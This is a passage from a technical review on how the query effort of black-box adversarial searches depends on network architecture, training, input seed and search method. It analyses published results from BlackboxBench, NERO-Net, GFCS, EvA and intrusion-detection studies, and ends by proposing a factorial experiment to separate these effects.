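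| Search | Budget | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | Inception v3 ÷ VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | l∞ | 598 | 869 | 1,309 | 2.2 |
| DFO, full covariance | l∞ | 229 | 270 | 711 | 3.1 |
| DFO, diagonal covariance | l∞ | 261 | 538 | 659 | 2.5 |
| SignHunter | l∞ | 125 | 139 | 572 | 4.6 |
| Square Attack | l∞ | 31 | 73 | 227 | 7.3 |
| Bandits | l2 | 1,647 | 1,669 | 2,572 | 1.6 |
| SimBA | l2 | 1,310 | 2,037 | 6,155 | 4.7 |
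| Square Attack | l2 | 458 | 686 | 1,864 | 4.1 |

The order is the same in all eight rows, although VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are nearly tied in two of them. These networks therefore seem to differ in difficulty whichever of these searches the tester uses, but the number of parameters doesn't explain the difference. Inception v3 takes 1.6 times as many queries as VGG-16 in one row and 7.3 times as many in another, so a tester can't assume the ratio from one search will hold for another.

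Andriushchenko and colleagues used pretrained networks, so they did not control the training. Some of the gap could come from differences in training, even though none of the three networks was trained adversarially.

### Newer architectures in BlackboxBench

In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) used many more searches to compare more architectures. Their benchmark contains 16 searches that use scores and 13 that use only labels. Most need no gradients, but a few also use the gradients of a substitute network. To compare architectures, they started searches from 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, with an l∞ budget of 0.03 and at most 10,000 queries per image.

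Two of the five networks are newer designs. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and lets every patch influence every other. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with features borrowed from transformers. It appears in the study's text as ConvNeXt-Tiny, the smallest version, but in the list of accuracies as ConvNeXt-S, the next size up, so the table gives both parameter counts. These counts again follow from the standard designs.

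| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on ordinary images | Difficulty for most searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 144 million | 74.2% | Lower |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 76.1% | Lower |
| Inception v3 | 24 million | 77.3% | Mixed, sometimes as high as the newer networks |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 81.1% | Higher |
| ConvNeXt | 29 or 50 million | 83.6% | Higher |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that complex models are more robust than simple ones. If "complex" means having more parameters, their results contradict this, because VGG-19 has the most parameters and is in the group where failures are easier to find. The newer networks are complex only in the looser sense of having a more elaborate design, which a tester can't read off as a number.

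Their measure of difficulty also gives too little weight to failed searches. It divides the average number of queries in successful searches by the success rate, which leaves out the queries that failed searches used. Suppose a search succeeds on half the images for one network, averaging 500 queries when it succeeds, and on every image for another, averaging 2,000. The measure is 1,000 for the first network and 2,000 for the second, so it ranks the second as harder. But if each search is limited to 10,000 queries and failed searches are counted, the first network is harder, because it takes 10,500 queries per success and the second takes only 2,000.

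To explain this, Zheng and colleagues suggest that the newer networks have smoother decision boundaries. They plotted the boundaries on two-dimensional slices of the input space, each passing through three images. Class regions were fragmented on ResNet-50 and VGG-19, but larger and more continuous on the other three networks. This fits the view that the geometry of the boundaries determines search effort, though such a slice shows very little of a 150,528-dimensional space.

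In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues let the attack use each network's own gradients. ResNet, ConvNeXt and two families of transformers were all vulnerable, and they found the newer designs no more secure. The newer networks must therefore have plenty of failures within the budget. The networks differ in how quickly a search finds those failures without gradients, which a gradient attack's success rate can't measure.

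### Query limits and hard images

The comparison also depends on how far the search may change each pixel. When Zheng and colleagues raised the l∞ budget from 1/255 to 32/255, Square Attack's success rate rose from 31% to 100%, and that of Parsimonious, another gradient-free search, rose from 27% to 100%. At the larger budget, almost every method succeeded on every image, so only the number of queries, not the success rate, could distinguish an easy network from a hard one.

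A query limit that is too low can also hide differences between networks. A targeted search has to make the network choose one particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error at all. Zheng and colleagues allowed 100,000 queries for these searches because most methods wouldn't have succeeded even once with 10,000. At the lower limit, results from those methods would have made every network look equally unbreakable.

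Difficulty also varies greatly between images. On ResNet-50, every search failed or needed a very large number of queries on some images, while searches succeeded quickly on others. In visualizations of the decision boundary, the hard images were far from the boundary and the easy ones were close to several classes, which is consistent with the role of the critical radius.

Despite these differences, the averages changed little when Zheng and colleagues repeated the test on five different sets of 1,000 images. This is expected, because if each result lies between 0 and 10,000 queries, its standard deviation is at most 5,000, and the average over 1,000 independently chosen images has a standard error of at most 5,000/√1,000, or about 158 queries. A gap of several thousand queries between two networks' averages is therefore unlikely to come from the choice of images, but a gap of 50 might,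 especially if the tester uses different images for each network.

### Accuracy, image size and data

In the BlackboxBench table, the networks that are harder to find failures in are also more accurate, so accuracy matches the reported difficulty better than parameter count does. The decision boundary may lie further from typical images in more accurate networks, or the training that made them accurate may also have made them robust. Zheng and colleagues took trained networks from several sources, so their comparison can't separate these explanations from an effect of architecture.

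On CIFAR-10, they also used ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, whose accuracies all lie between 93.65% and 94.06%. Ranking these four architectures would be a better comparison because it would largely remove differences in accuracy and image size, but their analysis of architectures uses only ImageNet.

Image size could account for part of the gap between Inception v3 and the other networks. Zheng and colleagues resized images to between 32 and 400 pixels on a side and found that searches succeeded less often on small images. The same l∞ budget allows a larger l2 change in a larger image. With a budget of 0.03, every value can change by up to 0.03, so the l2 distance can reach 0.03√d for an image with d values. That is 1.7 for a 32-by-32 colour image and 11.6 for a 224-by-224 one.

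The earlier estimate for a guided search on a linear margin was π·d·r²/e² queries, where d is the input dimension, r is the distance to the boundary and e is the distance the search may move. An l∞ budget of ε lets the search move up to ε√d, which reduces the estimate to π·r²/ε², so d cancels out. Under a fixed l2 budget, effort grows in proportion to d. An image for Inception v3 has 1.8 times as many values as one for ResNet-50, so if r is the same, the estimate predicts equal effort under l∞ and 1.8 times as much under l2. Square Attack needed 3.1 times as many queries per success on Inception v3 under l∞ and 2.7 times as many under l2. Image size can't explain the whole gap unless r also grows with the image. It might, because changing the same visible pattern takes more pixels in a larger image.

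A change of dataset can be even more misleading. In *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wong and colleagues (2024) used evolutionary searches to raise neuron coverage on six networks. (They are a different group from Li, Mao and colleagues, who measured coverage against depth.) The best search usually combined an evolutionary algorithm with a local search. The table shows the best search's results for k-multisection coverage, which counts how many sections of each unit's output range the tests reach.

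| Network | Dataset | Units | Coverage before the search | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | MNIST | 52 | 37.8% | 86.5% |
| LeNet-4 | MNIST | 148 | 39.6% | 89.2% |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 268 | 36.3% | 83.6% |
| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 3,152 | 25.4% | 62.7% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 14,888 | 24.6% | 50.0% |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | 16,168 | 22.3% | 49.9% |

Across the six networks, the rank correlation between the number of units and the final coverage is −0.94, which would be significant at the 5% level. Li and colleagues report that coverage falls as networks and datasets become more complex. But nearly all the fall occurs where the dataset changes. Coverage drops by 21 percentage points between LeNet-5 and the CIFAR-10 network, and by another 13 between that network and VGG16.

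On the same dataset, size has little visible effect on coverage. Compared with LeNet-1, LeNet-4 has almost three times as many units and slightly higher coverage, while LeNet-5 has five times as many units and slightly lower coverage. The two VGG networks have almost equal coverage. Li and colleagues attribute part of the low coverage on ImageNet to the small number of images they used compared with the size of the validation set.

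Their running times have the same problem. The slowest method took nearly 800 minutes on VGG19, and times differed little among the LeNets. But moving from MNIST to CIFAR-10 also replaced greyscale images with colour ones, and moving to ImageNet made the images much larger, so each run of the network takes longer whether or not the search needs more runs.

### Training with the architecture held fixed

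Zheng and colleagues made the reverse comparison, keeping the architecture (ResNet-50) fixed and changing the training. They tested an ordinary version and adversarially trained ones. Their targeted searches could use up to 100,000 queries per image. The searches used a similar number of queries on both kinds of network but succeeded much less often on the adversarially trained ones.

The similar query counts don't mean that the effort was unchanged, because they leave out failed searches, as Zhang and colleagues' averages did.

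How much adversarial training helped depended on the search method. Among methods that see only the predicted labels, two random searches, SFA and RayS, still succeeded on more than 70% of images against every defence Zheng and colleagues tried, while two that estimate gradients, OPT and Sign-OPT, often succeeded on none.

Adversarial training also reverses the apparent relationship between accuracy and difficulty. Among the ordinarily trained networks in BlackboxBench, the more accurate ones tended to be harder to break. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50 is harder to break than the ordinarily trained one, even though adversarial training reduced its accuracy on ordinary images from 76.1% to between 43.5% and 62.8%, depending on the version. Accuracy can therefore rank networks wrongly when they were trained differently, even if it ranks similarly trained networks correctly.

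Search effort can change even when the network's design and weights stay the same, and a forecast based only on the network's structure would not reflect that change. RND, a defence in BlackboxBench, adds random noise to each input before the network processes it. The noise makes small differences between scores unreliable, which makes it harder to detect whether a change to the input helped. Zheng and colleagues found that RND mainly increased the number of queries and reduced the success rate only slightly.

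The available figures suggest that adversarial training has a larger effect than the choice between standard architectures. Inception v3 took between 1.6 and 7.3 times as many queries per success as VGG-16, depending on the search. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with DeepSearch, adversarial training multiplied queries per success by estimated factors of 26 and 93. The datasets, budgets and searches differed, so these figures support only a rough comparison. To compare the two effects properly, researchers would need to train at least two architectures in at least two ways each and test every combination.

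### Two networks, two kinds of training

In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) compared architectures with training held fixed, although they measured accuracy under attack, not the number of queries needed to find a failure. They argue that most studies of architecture and robustness use adversarially trained networks, which makes it hard to see what the architecture itself contributes. They therefore used an evolutionary algorithm to look for designs that resist attacks after ordinary training.

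The algorithm changes a network's layers, their connections and their settings, trains the new network, and keeps the best design. If C is the network's accuracy on unchanged images and A is the share of its correctly classified images that it still classifies correctly after an attack, the fitness of a design is

F = (1 + β²) · C·A / (C + β²·A).

With β = 4, the measure gives most weight to ordinary accuracy. The best network had C = 0.875 and A = 0.333, so F = 0.798. Valentim and colleagues calculated A using FGSM, an attack that takes a single step along the gradient. They expected a stronger attack to reduce A almost to zero for every design, which would leave the algorithm no basis for choosing between them.

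Valentim and colleagues ran the algorithm five times for 100 generations each, starting from NSGA-Net, an architecture found by an earlier evolutionary search. A rose by more than 18 percentage points between the first generations selected for robustness and the last. That increase can't be attributed to architecture alone, because the algorithm also changed the training method, the learning rate and the number of images per training step. They also noticed that small changes to a design affected A less predictably than C, which makes it less likely that a few structural measures could forecast robustness.

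Valentim and colleagues then trained the best design and NSGA-Net with the same two recipes, one ordinary and one adversarial, repeating each recipe ten times per design from different random starts. The table shows average accuracies on CIFAR-10. The rows with attacks count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. The 20-step attack is projected gradient descent, which is much stronger than a single-step attack.

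| Training | Attack | NSGA-Net, 3.4 million parameters | NERO-Net, 26.7 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.6% | 93.5% |
| Ordinary | One step, l∞ | 39.7% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary | 20 steps, l∞ | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary | 20 steps, l2 | 0.3% | 8.7% |
| Adversarial | None | 84.9% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial | One step, l∞ | 64.9% | 60.1% |
| Adversarial | 20 steps, l∞ | 50.8% | 44.7% |
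| Adversarial | 20 steps, l2 | 64.5% | 72.8% |

Training affected accuracy far more than architecture did under both attacks. Under the 20-step l∞ attack, switching from ordinary to adversarial training raised accuracy by an average of 48 percentage points, while switching from the smaller network to the larger one lowered it by 3. Under the l2 attack, the average effects were 64 points for training and 8 for architecture. But after ordinary training, the 20-step l∞ attack made both networks misclassify almost every image, so accuracy was too low to reveal a difference between them.

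The effect of architecture also changed direction depending on the training and the attack. Under the one-step l∞ attack, the larger network did 8 points better than the smaller one with ordinary training and 5 points worse with adversarial training. After adversarial training, it was less robust to l∞ attacks but more robust to l2 attacks. The larger network has eight times as many parameters, but that fact alone could not have predicted all these results. The two designs also differ in their connections and activation functions.

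Valentim and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may need more data, more time or a different recipe to work well on the larger network. This would complicate any study that holds training fixed, because the same number of passes through the same images may be enough for a small network and too few for a large one. A tester could instead tune the recipe for each size, but then both size and training would vary.

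One result favours structural forecasts. When Valentim and colleagues trained the same design ten times with the same recipe, the standard deviation of accuracy under attack was at most about 1.3 percentage points, so the design and recipe together determined average robustness quite closely. If the same were true of search effort, a team could measure average effort on one trained network and expect a similar average on another with the same design and recipe. Extending the forecast to a different size would still require knowing how size affects effort under that recipe.

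The study provides little information about gradient-free searches. Its strongest test was AutoAttack, which runs several attacks in turn, including the gradient-free Square Attack. Square Attack and one other method together reduced accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. But Square Attack ran only on images that the earlier, gradient-based attacks hadn't broken, so this result doesn't show how well it would have worked by itself.

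Other work also suggests that the placement of a network's layers and units matters more than their number. Valentim and colleagues cite a study of adversarially trained wide residual networks in which reducing width and depth in the last stage could improve robustness. Two networks with the same total depth could then differ in robustness because one has more of its layers near the output.

### Depth in intrusion detection

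Results from another field point in the opposite direction to BlackboxBench's. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) studied neural networks that classify computer traffic as harmless or malicious. An attacker changes the recorded features of the traffic, such as its timing or volume, until the network misclassifies it.

One study compared about 2,200 configurations of neural networks on a public dataset of network traffic. The networks had one to five hidden layers, 12 to 123 input features and one of three activation functions. Some were trained with dropout, which switches off units at random during training. The study attacked the networks with three gradient-based methods and measured the share of changed inputs that reversed a correct answer.

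The average success rate rose with each added hidden layer, and the trend appeared under all three attacks. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that deeper networks have more convoluted decision boundaries, which give gradient attacks more ways to succeed. Zheng and colleagues attribute the robustness of newer image classifiers to smoother boundaries. The two studies agree that convoluted boundaries make a network easier to break, but disagree about which designs produce them.

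The five networks differed in width and parameter count as well as depth, with hidden layers of 64, 128 or 512 units. The study therefore can't show whether a deep network of narrow layers would be more vulnerable than a shallow network with the same number of parameters. Differences in accuracy are a less likely explanation for the differences in vulnerability, because with 30 features all five networks classified more than 99.9% of ordinary traffic correctly.

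More features generally made the attacks more successful too. One reason is that the l∞ budget allows the same change to each feature, so the largest possible l2 change is about twice as long with 123 features as with 30. But the number of features alone would have given the wrong forecast at two of the budgets, where networks with 12 features were easier to attack than those with 30. elShehaby and Matrawy think this happened because the 12 features were the most important ones, so any successful attack had to change something the network relied on.

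Activation functions made a larger difference. Attacks succeeded much less often on networks with ReLUs than on networks with the two smoother functions. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute this to gradient masking, because a ReLU's slope is exactly zero when its input is negative. If they are right, the advantage may not carry over to gradient-free search. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, fooled a network with masked gradients on almost every image, even though the network had resisted several other attacks. A low success rate for gradient attacks therefore doesn't show that failures are hard to find by other means.

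The trend with depth might not carry over to a gradient-free search either, and elShehaby and Matrawy didn't run one. Deep networks were easier to attack on average, but an attack typically reduced their confidence in the correct class by less. Perhaps attacks barely changed the confidence on many inputs but changed the predicted class of a minority. If the scores really are flatter around most inputs, a gradient-free search would get less guidance on a deep network than on a shallow one, and it might need more queries even though gradient attacks succeed more often.

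The researchers' boldest claim is that a suitable architecture can make a network more robust than adversarial training can. Without adversarial training, a network with one hidden layer, 30 features and ReLUs had an attack success rate below 30% at the largest budget. Adversarially trained networks with four and five hidden layers had rates above 50% and 60%. But those networks used all 123 features, so the comparison changed depth, features and training at once. To isolate the effect of training, the researchers would have to compare the shallow network with an adversarially trained copy.

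### Repeated attempts on language models

For language models, size is even harder to separate from training. A developer's small and large models may differ in how much text they were trained on and how much work went into teaching them to refuse harmful requests. The developer may also add filters that check requests or answers, which can make failures harder to find without changing the model's parameter count, much as RND does for an image classifier.

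Some developers report the share of attacks that succeed within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. A ranking by size may depend on which of these three query limits the reader chooses, as it did for the even and split networks.

If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate after one attempt determines the rates after ten and 100. For example, 5% after one attempt would become 40% after ten and 99% after 100. If reported rates rise more slowly, that indicates that cases differ in difficulty or that later attempts repeat earlier ones. Comparing model sizes would require all three rates for each model, with the same test cases, method of generating attempts and training recipe.

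## Whether difficulty lies in the network, the input or the search method

A structural measure has one value per network, so a forecast based on it is the same for every seed input. But search effort also depends on the seed and the search method. If the seed and method matter much more than the network, even a perfect measure of the network would barely help predict how long a particular search will take.

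### Splitting effort into terms

Effort varies by factors, such as one network taking four times as many queries as another, and logarithms turn factors into sums. For network n, seed i and method m,

log₂(queries) = μ + Nₙ + Iᵢ + Mₘ + (NM)ₙₘ + (NI)ₙᵢ + (IM)ᵢₘ + e.

Adding 1 to the logarithm doubles the effort. The overall average is μ, and N, I and M are the amounts by which a network, seed or method raises or lowers it. The terms in brackets are interactions. For example, (NM) is the difficulty a network poses for a particular method beyond what N and M predict separately. The remainder e covers the three-way interaction and luck. Luck alone can be large, since the effort of repeated blind random searches of one network from one seed has a standard deviation of about 1.85 doublings.

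Here is an example with two networks, three seeds and two methods, P and Q. To keep it simple, (IM) and e are zero.

| Seed | P on network A | P on network B | Q on network A | Q on network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 32 | 256 | 16 |
| 2 | 32 | 512 | 1,024 | 256 |
| 3 | 128 | 8,192 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Geometric mean | 32 | 512 | 1,024 | 256 |

By the geometric means, method P needs 16 times as many queries on B as on A, while method Q needs four times as many on A as on B, so the ranking of the networks reverses with the method. Averaged over both methods, B is twice as hard as A, but neither method alone gives that ratio.

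The seeds account for 59% of the variation in the logarithms, the network–method interaction for 22%, the methods for 10%, the network–seed interaction for 7% and the networks for 2%. A forecast based on N alone could therefore explain at most 2% of the variation. With a separate forecast for each method, the network's share rises to 38% for P and 13% for Q, so a forecast should specify the search method.

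Differences between seeds matter less to a tester who runs thousands of searches. In the example, the seed term has a standard deviation of about 2.4 doublings, so the average over 100 similarly drawn seeds has a standard error of only 0.24 doublings, or about 18%. A forecast that is useless for a single seed can therefore still be useful for a large batch. But the total number of queries depends on the ordinary mean, which is 2,912 for P on network B, far above the geometric mean of 512. To forecast the total, a tester also needs to know how much the seeds vary.

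### How much of an input's difficulty is shared between networks

The critical radius is the distance from an input to its nearest failure. It provides some evidence about the seed term because it doesn't depend on a search method. Bosman and colleagues measured it for 12 fully connected MNIST classifiers with ordinary training, using about 96 training images and 96 test images per network.

They considered 200 possible l∞ radii, from 0.001 to 0.399. Their version of binary search checks two of these in parallel, one third and two thirds of the way through the remaining range. Suppose the true radius is 0.1:

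1. The verifier starts on 0.133 and 0.267. It finds a failure within 0.133, so there must also be one within 0.267, and the procedure cancels that check.
2. It starts on 0.045 and 0.089. It proves that there is no failure within 0.089, which also settles 0.045.
3. The radius must lie between 0.089 and 0.133, and the procedure divides that range in the same way. It stops when it has a proof at 0.099 and a failure at 0.101, and records 0.099.

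On the training images, this took an average of 12 checks and three and a half hours of processor time for each pair of image and network, even though the networks are small.

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test found no significant departure of the radii from a log-normal distribution, in which their logarithms are normally distributed. This is consistent with the additive model. In the earlier estimate for guided search on a linear margin, effort was proportional to the square of the radius, so log-normal radii would produce log-normal effort with twice the spread on the logarithmic scale. However, a test on about 100 images can easily miss a departure in the tail, which contains the hardest images, and these have the greatest effect on total effort. For most of the adversarially trained networks in the study, the radii did not fit a log-normal distribution.

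Bosman and colleagues also checked whether images with a large radius on one network have a large radius on others. They describe the relationship as generally strong, but the rank correlation between pairs of networks averaged 0.55 on training images and only 0.39 on test images. If the logarithm of the radius is a sum of network, image and interaction terms, the correlation between two networks is

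(variance of image term) / (variance of image term + variance of interaction).

On this reading, roughly 55% of the variation among training images is common to all the networks, and 45% is specific to the pairing of network and image. For test images, the specific part is larger, about 61%. These figures are rough because the correlations use ranks. Testers usually start from images outside the training set, so the test figure is probably the better guide for them.

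The correlation varied widely between pairs of networks. On training images, it was 0.82 for relu_6_100 and relu_6_200, which have similar designs, but 0.18 for net and relu_4_1024. Some images that crossed the boundary after a small change on one network needed a much larger change on another. Bosman and colleagues suggest that architecture partly determines which images are robust. If so, a structural measure might help to predict the network–seed interaction even if it predicts average difficulty poorly. They trained the networks similarly, though, so the pattern might not hold for networks trained differently.

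Which network can be made to fail on more images also depends on the perturbation budget. With a budget of 0.012, net resisted every possible change on 100% of the training images it had classified correctly, and relu_4_1024 on 93%. With a budget of 0.04, the figures were 49% for net and 66% for relu_4_1024. A single term for each network can't represent this reversal, so a forecast has to specify the budget too.

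### A few images that use most of the queries

Search results confirm that images differ greatly in difficulty, even when most are easy. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, studied searches that use a surrogate, another network trained for the same task whose weights the tester has. Their method, GFCS, computes the surrogate's gradient at the current image and takes a step of fixed size along it. If the step doesn't improve the target network's margin, the search tries the opposite direction. If that fails too, it tries gradients of random mixtures of the surrogate's class scores.

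The search doesn't use the target's derivatives, but it needs more than the target's scores, so it isn't directly comparable with Square Attack or differential evolution. The table shows the median number of queries on ImageNet classifiers under an l2 budget. The surrogate was ResNet-152, and each network was tested on 2,000 images with a limit of 10,000 queries per image.

| Search | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
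|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-ODS | 117 | 91.5 | 275 |
| SimBA-ODS, steps ten times as long | 15 | 11 | 36 |
| P-RGF | 128 | 62 | 282 |
| P-RGF with ODS-RGF's settings | 48 | 16 | 90 |
| ODS-RGF | 44 | 33 | 77 |
| SimBA++ | 30 | 5 | 59 |
| GFCS | 6 | 4 | 18 |

GFCS succeeded on most images within a handful of queries, but a few took far more. Lord and colleagues report medians because they consider means inappropriate for such long-tailed results. A tester planning a query budget still has to account for the tail, because it contains most of the queries. With Inception v3, GFCS failed on 28 of the 2,000 images (1.4%). If each of those searches used its full allowance of 10,000 queries, together they used 280,000. That averages 140 queries for every image in the sample, almost eight times the median.

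The table can also be used to split search effort partly by source. Differences between search methods account for about 70% of the variation in the logarithms of the medians, differences between networks for 26%, and the interaction between method and network for 4%. Making SimBA-ODS's steps ten times as long reduced its median about eightfold on all three networks, a bigger change than switching from the hardest network to the easiest. Because the interaction is small, one factor per method and one per network reproduce most of the table, which is encouraging for forecasts. But all seven searches use gradients from the same surrogate, so their results may be more similar than those of unrelated methods would be. The medians also don't show the variation between images.

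The study doesn't track individual images across networks, so the long tail could come from images that are hard for every network or from particular pairings of image and network. Zheng and colleagues found hard images in BlackboxBench, but only for ResNet-50, so their results don't distinguish these explanations either.

### Evolutionary searches on five classifiers

*On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2023) reports per-image results for two searches on the same network. It uses a customised form of differential evolution in which each candidate is a list of pixels to change. A single-objective version searches only for changes that make the classifier fail, while a multi-objective version also favours changing fewer pixels. The paper compares both versions with BMI-FGSM, which uses an evolutionary search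 to approximate gradients.

Each search evolved 20 candidates for up to 400 generations, so a run could use about 8,000 queries. The researchers ran each search ten times on each of 50 ImageNet images. The table gives the results for VGG16. The last three columns are averages of each image's median, and the averages for BMI-FGSM include only the images on which it succeeded.

| Search | Images with a failure | Generations | Pixels changed | Seconds |
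|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-objective | 50 of 50 | 32 | 67 | 176 |
| Multi-objective | 50 of 50 | 90 | 54 | 547 |
| BMI-FGSM | 11 of 50 | 178 | 8,872 | 1,857 |

The single-objective search took a median of 4 generations on the easiest image and 94 on the hardest, or roughly 80 and 1,900 queries. The medians for the multi-objective search ranged from 8 to 377 generations. The multi-objective search took longer on almost every image, but on this network the order of difficulty was nearly the same for both searches, with a rank correlation of about 0.97. This agreement is less surprising because the two searches share their encoding and mutation rules.

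BMI-FGSM works differently but mostly succeeded on the same easy images. It succeeded on 11 of the 50 images, and ten of those were among the 19 on which the single-objective search needed 17 generations or fewer. This comparison is less reliable because BMI-FGSM's preprocessing seems to have made VGG16 misclassify at least one image before the search began, and because its original developers used a much larger population. BMI-FGSM also ran on ordinary processors while the other searches ran on graphics processors, so the run times can't show how much faster the other searches are.

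Bartlett and colleagues tried their two searches on VGG16, VGG19 and three ResNets, but they break down running times only for VGG16. The single-objective search succeeded in almost every run on all five networks, so its success rates hardly distinguish them. The multi-objective search did worse on some networks than on others.

| Network | Images on which the single-objective search succeeded significantly more often |
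|---|---|
| VGG16 | 11 of 50 |
| VGG19 | 7 of 50 |
| ResNet50 | 6 of 50 |
| ResNet101 | 17 of 50 |
| ResNet152 | 8 of 50 |

The gap between the two searches varies by network, but depth doesn't predict it. Among the ResNets, the gap was widest on the network of middle depth, and it was wider on VGG16 than on the deeper VGG19. The choice of seeds complicates the comparison between networks, because the researchers kept only images that VGG19 classified correctly with a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, so that none were extremely easy or hard for VGG19. The other networks may have been much more or less confident on the same images, which would make those networks look harder or easier for reasons unrelated to their design.

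*Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2024) reports a larger experiment, which ran five evolutionary searches on the same five networks, with 150 images, ten runs per combination and up to 600 generations. The single-objective search was again the most successful. One multi-objective search, based on the MOEA/D algorithm, had the same median success rate of 100% and took markedly fewer generations than the other multi-objective searches. But its running time was high because each generation involved more computation. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on whether the tester measures the number of generations or the running time.

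This experiment tested every network with every image and every method, in 37,500 runs, which is almost the design needed to estimate every term. But the published success rates pool the five networks, so they can't show how much of the variation each term explains. Anyone with the records of the individual runs could calculate this.

### Evolutionary search on graph networks

All the experiments so far concern images, where gradients often guide the search well. In other tasks, changing the search method can matter even more. A graph neural network classifies the points of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, and an attacker tries to mislead it by adding or removing links. A link is either present or absent, but a gradient attack has to treat it as if it could be partly present. The gradient measures the effect of a slight change to one link, which can differ from the effect of adding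 the whole link or changing two links at once.

*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm. Each candidate is a list of links to add or remove, and its fitness is the network's accuracy. Across the paper's experiments, the search lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points more than the best earlier attack, PRBCD, which uses gradients.

Even which method does better depends on how many links it may change. When the aim was to make the network misclassify one chosen point, PRBCD did better with one change and the genetic search did better with two or more. With up to ten changes on a citation graph called CoraML, PRBCD failed on 16 points and the genetic search on two. For this task, the researchers had to replace accuracy with a margin-based score, because accuracy on a single point stays the same until the prediction changes.

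The choice of objective also made a large difference in the main experiment. A basic genetic search that changed 5% of the links in CoraML left the network 78.9% accurate. Changing only the fitness function, to accuracy, lowered this to 54.0%. The network was the same in both cases, so a tester who had only the basic search would have thought it far more robust than it was.

A network that uses a robust form of averaging called Soft-Median held up comparatively well against both attacks. Akhondzadeh and colleagues needed to change at least 20% of the links to push its accuracy below that of a model that ignores links, whereas about 5% was enough for many of the other networks. So the genetic search did more damage, but it didn't remove the difference between this network and the rest. The study measured lost accuracy, not the number of queries needed to find a first failure, and the researchers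 acknowledge that their search runs the network many times.

### Whether the ranking of networks survives a change of method

Large differences in difficulty between networks seem more likely than small ones to persist when the search method changes. Inception v3 was the hardest of the three ImageNet networks in all seven surrogate-based searches that Lord and colleagues compared, and in the eight sets of results from Andriushchenko and colleagues. But the easiest network was ResNet-50 in the seven searches and VGG-16 in the eight sets of results.

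The surrogate probably explains part of the swap. ResNet-152 belongs to the same family as ResNet-50, so its gradients should be a better guide to that network than to VGG-16. Lord and colleagues also ran a version of their search that uses only the surrogate's gradient, with no fallback. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, it succeeded on 75.9% of the images for ResNet-50 and 58.6% for VGG-16. With four surrogates, one of them VGG-19, it succeeded on 96.5% for ResNet-50 and 98.7% for VGG-16. Changing the surrogates therefore reversed the order of the two networks. The two studies also used different images and budgets, so the surrogate may not fully explain the swap between them.

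In a simple model, the difference in search effort between two networks varies normally across methods, with a mean of g doublings and a standard deviation of s. A randomly chosen method then reverses the networks' average ranking with probability Φ(−g/s). With s = 1, about 2% of methods reverse the ranking when the average difference is fourfold (g = 2), and 31% do when it is 1.4-fold (g = 0.5). Most methods should therefore reproduce the much larger effect of adversarial training in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but they may not reproduce the difference between VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

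### How access and allowances change the measured effort

The method term also includes whatever the tester has besides the network. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 attacks that work on image classifiers without access to their internals. They sorted the attacks by four assumptions: whether the attacker can query the target repeatedly, what each answer contains, the quality of the attacker's initial data, and its quantity. They treat the availability of pretrained models, which can serve as surrogates, as a further factor.

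These assumptions often differ between the methods being compared. A new search may have a surrogate while the older one does not, and the result then combines the benefits of a better method and better access. Suya and colleagues gave a surrogate to one of the weaker, older methods and found that this overturned a published claim of superiority. Comparisons of networks can go wrong in the same way. A network that resembles a well-known public one may appear easy to break because testers have a good surrogate for it, which depends on what other people have published.

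More informative answers from a network don't always reduce the measured effort of finding a failure. Some services return scores for only the few most likely classes. Having these scores as well as the label can't make a failure harder to find, because a tester could ignore them and run a label-only search. Yet when Suya and colleagues adapted existing methods to this setting, they improved on the best previous results but still fell short of the best label-only searches. Researchers have studied label-only access much more thoroughly. Measured effort is therefore only an upper limit on the effort a network requires, and it can fall when someone invents a better search.

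The choice of search budget causes a similar problem. Comparisons of transfer attacks, which prepare an input on a surrogate model before trying it on the target, usually give each attack the same number of computing steps. Suya and colleagues argue for equal time instead, and found that some attacks with quick steps then succeed more often. For a search that queries the target, the time spent choosing each candidate also matters, as the MOEA/D results show.

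### An experiment that would separate the terms

To estimate the terms, researchers would have to run every method on every network from every seed. They could train small image classifiers with every combination of four depths, four widths and two training recipes, such as ordinary and adversarial training, so that depth and width vary independently. Training each combination twice from different random starts gives 64 networks. No structural measure can predict the difference in difficulty between two networks that differ only in their random start, so that difference limits the accuracy of a structural forecast.

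The search methods should differ in how they work, for example Square Attack, differential evolution, gradient estimation and a label-only search. Running these four methods on 64 networks and 100 seeds, three times per combination, would take 76,800 runs and at most 768 million queries if each run is limited to 10,000. A computer classifying 10,000 small images per second would process that many queries in about 21 hours, not counting the time to choose candidates. All 64 networks should classify every seed correctly, or the comparison would mix search effort with ordinary accuracy. This requirement favours clear, easy images, so the results might not hold for borderline ones.

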